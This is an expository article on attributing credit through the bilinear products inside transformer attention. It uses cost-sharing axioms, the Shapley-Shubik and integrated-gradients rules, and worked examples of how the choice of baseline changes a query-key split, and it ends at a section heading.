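# Assigning credit through the products inside transformer attention

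## Products inside attention and the problem of dividing credit

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data as a sequence of units. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The characteristic operation of a transformer, attention, moves information from one position in the sequence to another. To explain why a model produced a particular output, researchers often use attribution methods, which divide credit for the output among the inputs or internal parts of the network. Dividing credit is easy where a network multiplies its input by a fixed number. But attention also multiplies together quantities that both come from the input, and it is unclear how much credit for the product each one should get. Economists have long faced a similar problem in cost sharing, the theory of how to split a joint cost among the people who caused it.

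### One attention head

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 numbers and with eight attention heads working side by side in each attention layer. A head takes the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$, which starts out as the embedding and changes from layer to layer, and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

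$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product: the head multiplies matching coordinates, adds up the results and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of coordinates. This gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

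Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products over many coordinates tend to grow large, which they suspected would leave the next step with extremely small gradients. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

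The head then multiplies $o_i$ by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as doing two separable jobs. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and the matrix applied to $o_i$ determine what information it moves.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that these formulas contain two products in which both factors depend on the input. The score multiplies the query by the key, and the output multiplies the attention weight by the value. Both operations are bilinear, meaning linear in each factor when the other is held fixed.

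Multiplication by $W_Q$ is different, because $W_Q$ is the same for every text the model reads. If $x_i$ doubles, the query doubles, but if the vectors at two different positions both double, the attention score between them quadruples. To show the contrast, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording its attention weights, and running it again with those weights instead of computing new ones. In a transformer with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the output scores are then a linear function of the tokens, because the second product (attention weights times values) has become multiplication by a constant and the first (queries times keys) is no longer used.

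### Shares, baselines and removal

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions to a prediction, one for each input feature, relative to a reference input. Credit can also be divided among things other than input features. A participant is anything that receives a share, such as a single coordinate, a token, a query, a key, a value or a learned feature. The reference input is called the baseline and represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they already implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Their paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image models and an embedding of zeros for text.

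Completeness is the requirement that the shares sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $A_i$ the share of participant $i$. The same condition is called conservation in work on relevance propagation, efficiency in game theory and budget balance in cost sharing. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a share their meaning. Without it, a share of 12 may still rank above a share of 6, but we can't say what total the 12 is part of.

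Two simple measures recur throughout the literature. Leave-one-out (LOO) is the change in output when only one participant returns to its baseline. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and multiplying by the input scales it to an estimate of the participant's whole effect.

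On a linear function, removing an input and computing gradient times input give the same attribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a person's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. If the person puts 100 into the first and 10 into the second, $C$ is 205. Withdrawing the first investment lowers $C$ by 105, and withdrawing the second lowers it by 100. Gradient times input gives the same two figures, which sum to 205. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that on a linear model every method with completeness and two other common properties, sensitivity and linearity, reduces to gradient times input.

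### Three times four

The simplest attention score comes from a query and a key with one coordinate each. Suppose the query is 3, the key is 4, and the baseline for both is zero. With $d = 1$ the scaling has no effect, so the score is $3 \times 4 = 12$.

If the query is 3 and the key is 4, the score is $3 \times 4 = 12$. Removing the query reduces the score to $0 \times 4 = 0$, a loss of 12. Removing the key reduces it to $3 \times 0 = 0$, also a loss of 12. The two losses total 24, twice the original score. Gradient times input also assigns a total of 24. The derivative of the score with respect to the query is the key, so the query receives $3 \times 4 = 12$. The derivative with respect to the key is the query, so the key receives $4 \times 3 = 12$. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the derivative with respect to the query to trace credit through real attention heads.

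Ancona and colleagues show that removing one input is equivalent to multiplying that input by its average derivative as it alone moves between zero and its actual value. Here the derivative of the product with respect to the query is 4 throughout that range, so the average equals the derivative at the end point and the two measures coincide.

| Calculation | Output | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Sum of shares |
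|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3, fixed weight 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Query 3, key 4 | 12 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | 24 |
| Three inputs: 2, 3 and 4 | 24 | 24, 24 and 24 | 24, 24 and 24 | 72 |

The last row extends an example of You and colleagues, who multiply three inputs and observe that the removal of any one of them wipes out the whole 24. The overcount follows the number of factors, and a theorem of Euler's explains why. A function is homogeneous of degree $n$ if scaling all its inputs by $t$ scales its output by $t^n$. Differentiate both sides of $f(tx) = t^n f(x)$ with respect to $t$, set $t = 1$, and the result is

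$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n f(x)$$

The left side is the total credit that gradient times input assigns. For a linear function without a constant term, $n$ is 1 and the total equals the function's output. A query times a key has degree 2, so the total is twice the score. This is still true when the query and key have 64 coordinates each, because the product of each matching pair is counted twice. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists gradient times input as failing completeness in general, and proposes a method that restores it by restricting the network to functions of degree 1 (for positive scaling).

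A whole attention head is more complicated than a bare product because the softmax sits between the two multiplications. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under the simplifying assumption that scores and inputs average to zero, the credit gradient times input assigns to a head's inputs equals the credit at its output plus twice a term that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. The route through the values accounts for all of the output's credit, and the routes through the query and the key each add the covariance term once.

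The problem also arises when the baseline isn't zero. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount bought, times the price, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual increase. If the firm used these figures to set bonuses for its purchasing and manufacturing departments, it would hold them responsible for more spending growth than occurred.

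Each 12 correctly measures how much the score would change if that factor alone were missing, and You and colleagues treat LOO as the reference for judging other methods. The error is to read the two values as shares of the change. The 12 is an interaction term, the part of the change that appears only when both factors move from their baselines together, and LOO counts it in full for each. Completeness requires the two shares to sum to 12, so they cannot both be 12, and any method that satisfies it must differ from LOO on at least one factor. Agreement with LOO and completeness therefore conflict wherever a network multiplies.

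Products also cause problems outside attention. Ancona and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline and was designed to satisfy completeness. It violated completeness and stopped giving meaningful results on recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another.

### Why queries and keys need a share

Treating the attention weights as constants avoids the first product and gives all the credit to the values. CP-LRP, the variant of relevance propagation that Ali and colleagues proposed, does this. Credit assignment becomes linear, but the tokens that supplied the query get zero credit by construction, as Ali and colleagues note, and a token that supplied a key gets credit only for its value.

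Freezing the attention weights is acceptable if the aim is to learn what information reached the output, but it leaves unexplained why the head read from one position and ignored the others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in work at the AI company Anthropic. The group had been drawing attribution graphs, which map how learned features inside a model influence one another, with the attention weights frozen. In one case, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku read a passage that mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after a second "Aunt", and it supplied "Sally". The graph correctly showed a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show how the model had picked out that token. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the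 letter B in the list of options, but it missed the interesting part, which was how the model had told the right option from the wrong ones.

Both gaps lie in the attention scores, which are computed from dot products of queries and keys. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers still lacked tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. They attributed part of the difficulty to the dot product, which returns a single number and so hides how the two tokens interacted to produce it.

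### The choices behind a division

Most attempts to divide the product belong to one of three families. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline and credits each with its change times its average derivative along the line. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches participants from baseline to input one at a time and averages each participant's effect over all orders. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, passes the output score backward through the network one operation at a time, using rules meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

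Methods can assign credit differently, even within the same family. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, complain that different LRP rules produce different scores, with no way to tell what a score means or which rule is better. Much of the disagreement comes from a few choices that the designer of a method has to make, explicitly or by default.

The first choice is the baseline, which defines what counts as absence and therefore how much of a score is interaction. A query of zero and an average query are different baselines. The second choice is the path from the baseline to the input. In the example above, if the query rises from 0 to 3 while the key is still 0, the score does not change, and raising the key afterwards adds all 12. In the opposite order, raising the query adds all 12. Some sets of axioms allow only one rule for dividing the credit.

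The designer also has to choose what receives credit. Chen and colleagues divide credit at each attention head equally among query, key and value, and report that their results are stable across the alternatives they tried. A method that credits tokens faces another difficulty, because one token can supply both the query and the key. The order of operations also matters, at least for methods that work backward through one product at a time. If the shares depend on which multiplication the program performs first, two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions, which violates implementation invariance. Finally, the designer has to decide whether to hold the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, or to pass credit back through the softmax to the scores, as the later variant AttnLRP does.

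One can also leave the product whole. Kamath and colleagues write an attention score as a sum of terms, each belonging to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In the small example, the single term would be 12, and it would belong jointly to the 3 and the 4.

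## What cost-sharing axioms settle about a product

To divide the 12 between the query and the key, we need a reason to prefer one split to another. Economists who study cost sharing look for such reasons by listing axioms, properties that any acceptable rule should have, and working out which rules satisfy them all. Sun and Sundararajan brought this approach to attribution in 2011, six years before integrated gradients appeared. They found that, for products, exactly one rule satisfies a short list of axioms.

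As before, the task is to divide the change in a function $f$ from a baseline $x'$ to an input $x$ into shares $A_i$ that satisfy completeness. Sun and Sundararajan assume that $f$ is known exactly rather than estimated from data, which is true of the arithmetic inside a trained network. Classical cost sharing is a special case in which the baseline is zero demand, the function is total cost, and cost never falls when someone demands more. Attribution drops that last condition, so shares can be negative.

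### Five axioms

Besides completeness, Sun and Sundararajan impose five conditions.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Dummy | If $f$ does not depend on $x_i$, then $A_i = 0$. |
| Additivity | For the same baseline and input, $A_i(f+g) = A_i(f) + A_i(g)$. |
| Anonymity | If the variables exchange labels, the shares move with the labels and otherwise stay the same. |
| Conditional Nonnegativity | If $f$ never decreases as $x_i$ increases between baseline and input, then $A_i \ge 0$ when $x_i \ge x_i'$, and $A_i \le 0$ when $x_i \le x_i'$. |
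| Affine Scale Invariance | Replacing $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$, with $c > 0$, and adjusting $f$ to compensate changes no share. |

A dot product is a sum of products, one for each pair of matching coordinates, so under Additivity one can divide each product separately and add up the results. Under Dummy, a coordinate gets nothing from products that don't contain it. Conditional Nonnegativity excludes shares with the wrong sign, and Anonymity means a rule can't give the query a larger share just because it is the query.

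Affine Scale Invariance requires that a share not depend on an input's units or zero point, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The axiom suits queries and keys particularly well because their relative size is arbitrary. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 makes every query ten times larger and every key ten times smaller, but all the attention scores stay the same.

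Completeness, Anonymity and Affine Scale Invariance are enough to divide $3 \times 4$ between the query and the key. If we measure the query in units of 3 and the key in units of 4, both go from 0 to 1 and the function becomes $12uv$, where $u$ and $v$ are the rescaled query and key. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves this function unchanged, so by Anonymity they get equal shares, and by completeness each share is 6. By Affine Scale Invariance, the shares are the same in the original units.

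The same argument gives 6 and 6 for a query of 0.1 and a key of 120. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to this kind of result. When a model multiplies $d$ independent features centered at zero, the Shapley value of each feature is the output divided by $d$, regardless of the feature's own value. It is true that an equal split doesn't show which factor was larger, but for queries and keys this loses no information, because the engineer's rescaling can make either one larger.

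A rule that does respond to size can change the shares under the rescaling, even though the head's computation stays the same. Serial cost sharing, which Friedman and Moulin characterize by axioms in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, is such a rule. It raises all participants' values at the same absolute speed and stops each one when it reaches its final value. For a query of 3 and a key of 4, it gives 4.5 of the 12 to the query and 7.5 to the key. After the rescaling, the query is 30 and the key is 0.4, and the shares become 11.92 and 0.08.

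### Paths and orders

Most of the rules in this literature are path methods. Choose a route $\gamma(t)$ that leads from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$, with each variable moving in one direction only. At every moment, credit each variable with its own effect on $f$, and add up the effects along the way:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

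The shares sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, because at each moment the separate effects add up to the total change in $f$. A weighted average of several such routes also counts as a path method.

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that for a product of two factors the integral is an area. If the query is 3 and the key is 4, their product is the area of a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, which is 12, with the query on the horizontal axis and the key on the vertical one. A path runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. The query's share is the area below the path, and the key's share is the area above it. If the query increases first, the path follows the bottom edge and then goes straight up, so there is no area below it and the key gets all 12.

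The two path methods that matter most here both give each factor 6. The Aumann-Shapley method (the older name for integrated gradients) uses the straight line, which cuts the rectangle in half. The Shapley-Shubik method is the Shapley value with the variables as participants, and here it averages shares of 0 and 12 with shares of 12 and 0.

*Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) relates both methods to ways of rationing a scarce good. Aumann-Shapley corresponds to giving everyone the same proportion of their claim, and Shapley-Shubik to serving people in random order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) connects the two methods by dividing each variable's change into many small steps, treating each step as a separate participant, and averaging over all orders of the steps. As the steps get smaller, nearly all orders trace paths close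 to the straight line between the start and end points, so for smooth functions the Shapley value of the steps approaches Aumann-Shapley.

### One rule for multilinear functions

Sun and Sundararajan's main theorem concerns functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{I} c_I \prod_{i \in I} x_i + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

The first part is multilinear: a sum of products in which no variable occurs twice, with $I$ running over sets of variables and $c_I$ a fixed coefficient. The second part is additive, meaning that each $g_i$ depends on one variable only and may have any shape. On this class exactly one attribution method satisfies the five axioms (with Dummy strengthened to cover functions that ignore a variable only between the baseline and the input). Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik both satisfy the axioms, so on this class they must be the same method. For two factors it gives

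$$A_1 = (x_1 - x_1')\,\frac{x_2 + x_2'}{2}, \qquad A_2 = (x_2 - x_2')\,\frac{x_1 + x_1'}{2}$$

Each factor's credit is its own change times the average of the other factor's old and new values. With a baseline of zero, each factor gets half the product, but other baselines can give unequal shares.

For the additive part, Additivity and Dummy give each variable the change in its own $g_i$, since no other variable affects it. For the multilinear part, Additivity, Conditional Nonnegativity and the stronger form of Dummy leave only methods that take a weighted average over the orders in which variables can switch from baseline to input. The weights may still depend on the baseline and the input. Affine Scale Invariance removes this dependence, because any baseline and input that differ in every variable can be rescaled to all zeros and all ones. Anonymity then makes the weights equal, which leaves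 Shapley-Shubik. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains a similar step for games whose players are either present or absent, where adding Anonymity to linearity, Dummy and completeness leaves only the Shapley value.

For a product, a smooth path method is a weighted average over the orders in which the factors can be switched from baseline to final value, because the product is linear in each factor. Suppose a path has taken factor $j$ through a fraction $\gamma_j(t)$ of its change by time $t$. When another factor moves, its effect depends linearly on the current value of factor $j$. A factor 30% of the way along has the same influence, on average, as one that is at its final value with probability 0.3 and at its baseline otherwise. Now let each factor jump once, at a random time independent of the others, with probability $\gamma_j(t)$ of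 having jumped by time $t$. The average effect of a factor's jump equals its share under the smooth path. Each draw of the jump times puts the factors in some order, and the weight on an order is the probability of drawing it.

On the straight line, all factors have the same distribution of jump times. Every order is then equally likely, and the average is the Shapley-Shubik share. In symbols,

$$\int_0^1 t^k (1-t)^{n-1-k}\, dt = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}$$

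The left side is the weight the straight line gives to the case in which a particular set of $k$ other factors has already changed. The right side is the fraction of orders in which exactly those $k$ factors come before the factor being credited.

Researchers are still designing new paths. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists variants that avoid regions with large gradients or pass through blurred versions of the input, and argues that the path "is not merely an implementation detail". That is clearly true for a complicated network, but for a single product, changing the path can only change the probability of each order of the factors, as long as no factor reverses direction.

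Conversely, if Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik agree on a function for every baseline and input, then the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. With two variables, the difference between the methods depends on the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, which measures how strongly one variable changes the effect of the other. The straight line from baseline to input divides the rectangle between them into two triangles, and the methods agree only if the derivative has the same integral over both. This holds for every baseline and input only if the derivative is constant.

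Outside the class, integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik can give very different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives the whole increase of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller number all along the line, while Shapley-Shubik gives each variable half. They call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi use $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, where the output is 216. Integrated gradients splits it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, and Shapley-Shubik splits it into 170 and 46. They add that for continuous variables infinitely many methods satisfy Dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry, so further axioms are needed to choose one. Friedman and Moulin had found such axioms for cost sharing. Among scale-invariant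 methods that satisfy Additivity and Dummy, only Aumann-Shapley charges average cost when goods are interchangeable. Requiring instead that nobody's share falls when their demand rises leads to weighted averages over the orders in which demands are added.

### The purchasing example

An example from Sun and Sundararajan illustrates the rule. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. Its spending rose by 86 as the amount went from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. These three changes can happen in six orders.

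| Order of changes | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| Amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 86 |
| Price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 | 86 |
| Price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 | 86 |
| Rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 | 86 |
| Rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Average | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

The last row is, up to rounding, the only division that satisfies the axioms. The table also shows that derivatives at the final values gave too much, 130.5 in all, because they assigned each factor the credit it gets when it changes last. Gradient times input and leave-one-out likewise treat the query and the key as if each changed last.

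Multiplying out the changes gives the same shares. If each factor had changed alone, the amount would have added 1 to spending, the price 44 and the exchange rate 2, for a total of 47. Pairs of changes add interaction terms of 11 for amount and price, 0.5 for amount and rate, and 22 for price and rate, and all three changes together add 5.5. The rule assigns each single effect to its own factor, splits each pair term equally between its two factors, and splits the triple term equally among all three. The amount's share is therefore $1 + 5.5 + 0.25 + 1.83 = 8.58$.

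Financial analysts often leave undivided the part of a change that comes from both factors together. A portfolio's return is a sum of weights times returns, the same form as the output of an attention head. Sun and Sundararajan describe the standard way to compare a portfolio with a benchmark, which reports one term for the difference in weights, one for the difference in returns, and a leftover term for the two together. They complain that the leftover is needed to make the total add up but gives no insight. Their rule gives half of it to the weights and half to the returns.

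Averaging over every order would be slow for a long product, since 20 factors have more than $10^{18}$ orders. Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm that computes each share exactly in time quadratic in the number of factors.

### Giving up Anonymity

Each of the six orders in the table satisfies every axiom except Anonymity, and so does any fixed mixture of them. Without Anonymity, the amount's share can be anything from 1 to 18, the price's from 44 to 82.5, and the exchange rate's from 2 to 30.

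For two factors and a baseline of zero, the range is as wide as it could be, because whichever factor moves last gets the full 12. Let $w$ be the weight on the order in which the query moves first. Then

$$A_{\text{query}} = 12(1 - w), \qquad A_{\text{key}} = 12w$$

As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the split covers every division from all credit for the query to all credit for the key. Completeness, Dummy, Additivity, Conditional Nonnegativity and Affine Scale Invariance therefore allow any division of the product in which neither share is negative. Only Anonymity requires the split to be equal.

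Adding more factors doesn't help. Sundararajan and Najmi multiply three variables that all equal 1, in a setting where each is almost always 0, and add them in a fixed order. The third variable gets almost all the credit. They use this example to dispute an earlier claim that the other Shapley value axioms make symmetry redundant.

Sun and Sundararajan adopt Anonymity because they see no reason in advance to treat the variables differently. That judgment depends on the application and can't be derived mathematically. It is easy to accept for a query and a key, which enter the dot product in the same way. An attention weight and a value play less similar roles, so whether to treat them equally is debatable. CP-LRP gives all the credit to the value. With a zero baseline, changing the weight first and then the value gives the same division, so Anonymity is the only one of the five axioms that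 excludes it.

### The dispute over integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued more broadly in 2017 that, for deep networks in general, only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Dummy, linearity and completeness, and that only the straight-line path also preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two variables equal shares whenever swapping them never changes the function and they have equal baselines and equal values. The researchers based the claim about path methods on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, arguing that attribution with a zero baseline is the same mathematical problem.

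Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that it isn't. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost function is smooth and never decreases, and that no share is negative. A network's output often decreases as an input rises, and its attributions have to allow negative numbers. Once negative shares are possible, a path may double back. Their counterexample uses the product $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 0)$. The path goes up to $(0, 1)$, across to $(1, 1)$ and down to $(1, 0)$. Along it, $x_1$ gets $1$ and $x_2$ gets $-1$, even though the output and $x_2$ are both zero at each end. This attribution method satisfies all four of the original axioms.

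Another of their constructions is a path that loops around the boundary several times before following the straight line. For a query of 3 and a key of 4, one clockwise loop changes the shares from 6 and 6 to 18 and $-6$. The 2017 list of axioms for path methods allows this.

Lerma and Lucas had already found a gap in the argument for the straight line. Preserving symmetry restricts a path only when two variables have the same baseline and the same value, so the path may bend when either differs. One of their bent paths would give the query 6.17 and the key 5.83. They call the construction artificial and see no reason to use it, but it shows that the straight line is not the only path that preserves symmetry.

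Neither objection applies to the 2011 theorem, which Sun and Sundararajan proved directly for attribution. They warned that it was "not clear" whether the uniqueness results of cost sharing would carry over. Raising the key never lowers the score while the query is positive, so Conditional Nonnegativity excludes the looping path, which gives the key a share of $-6$. Affine Scale Invariance excludes the bent path because it requires the path to keep the same shape for all inputs.

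The repair for general networks adds a similar condition, which Lundstrom and colleagues call non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no share be negative if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline toward its final value. Together with linearity, completeness and Dummy, this condition characterizes weighted averages of paths that never double back, at least for smooth functions and, with some technical conditions, for common networks. Adding it also repairs the reduction to cost sharing on which Sundararajan and Najmi had based another uniqueness claim.

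In 2023, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gave several sets of conditions that single out the straight-line path. Symmetry and Affine Scale Invariance are enough among methods that use one path without doubling back. Another set combines linearity, completeness, Affine Scale Invariance and non-decreasing positivity with proportionality, which requires shares to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. A further set replaces proportionality with the condition that if one variable's derivative is uniformly larger than another's, it can't get less credit per unit of change.

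The remaining characterization uses the way integrated gradients divides products of powers. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides a term such as $x_1^{100} x_2$ in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit, whereas Shapley-Shubik would give it half. Any method that divides all such terms in proportion to the exponents, and whose shares for a smooth function are the limit of its shares for the function's polynomial approximations, must be integrated gradients. When every factor in a product occurs once, all the exponents are 1 and the split is equal.

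Choosing these conditions over others therefore matters for curved functions and repeated variables, but not for $3 \times 4$. Even with the repaired proofs, the 2023 paper describes a single best attribution method as unlikely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise concludes that the agreement of several characterizations strengthens the case for integrated gradients, but that the method still depends on assumptions.

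### What the theorem covers in a transformer

The multilinear theorem applies to one product at a time, with that product's factors as the participants. An attention score is multilinear in the coordinates of the query and the key because each term of the dot product contains one coordinate from each. With a zero baseline, each term is split equally between its two coordinates, so the query gets half the score and the key gets the other half, whether they have one coordinate each or 64. The theorem also covers the product of attention weights and values, if one treats the weights as independent variables and considers a single coordinate of the head's output.

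The theorem doesn't determine which variables share the credit, and that choice can change the sign of an answer. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites. The price per click doubles, from \$1 to \$2 on search pages and from 1 cent to 2 cents elsewhere. Search clicks stay at 100 while clicks elsewhere grow from 100 to 10,000, so spending rises from \$101 to \$400. If the variables are the price and number of clicks for each kind of advertising, the rule attributes \$150.50 of the increase to higher prices. If the advertiser first averages the price over all clicks, that average falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents, and the same rule attributes about −\$2,397 to price. Both calculations satisfy all five axioms. Sun and Sundararajan prefer to assign credit within each kind of advertising and then add the results, because both prices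 rose.

The theorem does not cover a complete attention head. The softmax divides exponentials by a sum of exponentials, so the head's output is not multilinear in its queries and keys. A score is not always multilinear in the tokens either, because a position that attends to itself supplies both the query and the key. Dividing the credit for each multiplication fairly and passing the shares backward does not extend the theorem to the whole network, because the axioms then hold for each step but may fail for the function the steps compute together.

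## How the choice of baseline changes the split

The symmetric rule for products needs a baseline to give a single answer. It splits $3 \times 4$ into 6 and 6 when both the query and the key start at zero. From other starting points, the same rule can give one factor all the credit or a negative share.

### Two single effects and an interaction

Suppose the query goes from $q'$ to $q$ and the key from $k'$ to $k$. Multiplying out the two changes gives three terms:

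$$qk - q'k' = (q - q')\,k' + q'\,(k - k') + (q - q')(k - k')$$

The first term is the effect of changing the query alone, and the second is the effect of changing the key alone. The third is the interaction term. The symmetric rule gives each factor its own single effect and half of the interaction term:

$$A_q = (q - q')\,k' + \tfrac{1}{2}(q - q')(k - k') = (q - q')\,\frac{k + k'}{2}$$

The query's share is its change times the average key, $(q - q')(k + k')/2$, which is the share that Sun and Sundararajan's theorem singled out. The same steps give the key's share, $(k - k')(q + q')/2$. The Shapley value gives the query's share by averaging the effect of changing the query first, $(q - q')k'$, and the effect of changing it second, $(q - q')k$. Integrated gradients gives the same share by multiplying the query's change by the average key along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

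For a query and key with many coordinates, the query's share of an attention score is the dot product of the query's change with the average key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

With three factors, each factor's share is its change times a weighted sum of products of the other two factors' values. Sun and Sundararajan give the correct weights, which are one third each for the product of the two old values and the product of the two new values, and one sixth for each of the two products that mix an old value with a new one. Multiplying each factor's change by the averages of the other two gives the wrong total. In the example of the firm's foreign spending, the shares would be 8.125, 61.875 and 14.625, which add up to 1.375 less than the actual increase of 86.

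### Three times four from four baselines

The table applies the rule to a query of 3 and a key of 4.

| Baseline (query, key) | Change in score | Query alone | Key alone | Interaction | Query's share | Key's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| (1, 5) | 7 | 10 | −1 | −2 | 9 | −2 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the whole 12 is interaction, and the rule splits it equally between the query and the key. With a baseline of (3, 0), the query doesn't change, so it gets no credit. With a baseline of (1, 5), the key falls from 5 to 4. Because the query is positive, that drop on its own lowers the score, so the key's share is negative.

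Subtracting one share from the other shows when the split is even. The interaction term cancels, leaving

$$A_q - A_k = q\,k' - q'\,k$$

The shares are equal only if the baseline shrinks the query and the key by the same proportion. A baseline of zero does this, and so does (1.5, 2), which gives each a share of 4.5. The even split therefore comes from using a zero baseline, and most other baselines give an uneven one. This is consistent with Affine Scale Invariance, which applies when the baseline, the input and the function shift together, because here only the baseline moves.

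Setting only one factor's baseline to zero fixes the total change in the score, but not how that change is split between the query and the key. If the query starts at 0, the score always rises by 12, but the query's share is $6 + 1.5k'$, where $k'$ is the key's starting value. The share is 6 if the key starts at 0, 9 if it starts at 2, and 12 if it starts at its actual value of 4.

The baseline also determines what counts as interaction. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines a pure interaction as a function that depends on every participant in a group and on nothing else, and that is zero whenever any participant is at its baseline. The paper proves that, for a fixed baseline, every function breaks down into pure interactions in exactly one way. The Shapley value divides each pure interaction equally among its participants. With a baseline of zero for both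 $q$ and $k$, the product $qk$ is a pure interaction. With a baseline of $q=1$ and $k=2$, the pure interaction between them is $(q-1)(k-2)$, and the rest of the product consists of a term in $q$ alone, a term in $k$ alone, and a constant.

Sun and Sundararajan considered and rejected a shortcut that avoids nonzero baselines by attributing the input and the baseline separately, each from zero, and subtracting the results. With the baseline (3, 0), it would give the query $6 - 0 = 6$, even though the query did not change. With the baseline (1, 5), it would give each factor 3.5, crediting the key with an increase when the key's change lowered the score. They explain that the shortcut follows a path from the baseline to zero and then from zero to the input, and ignores how the function behaves between the baseline and the input.

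### What absence means for a token

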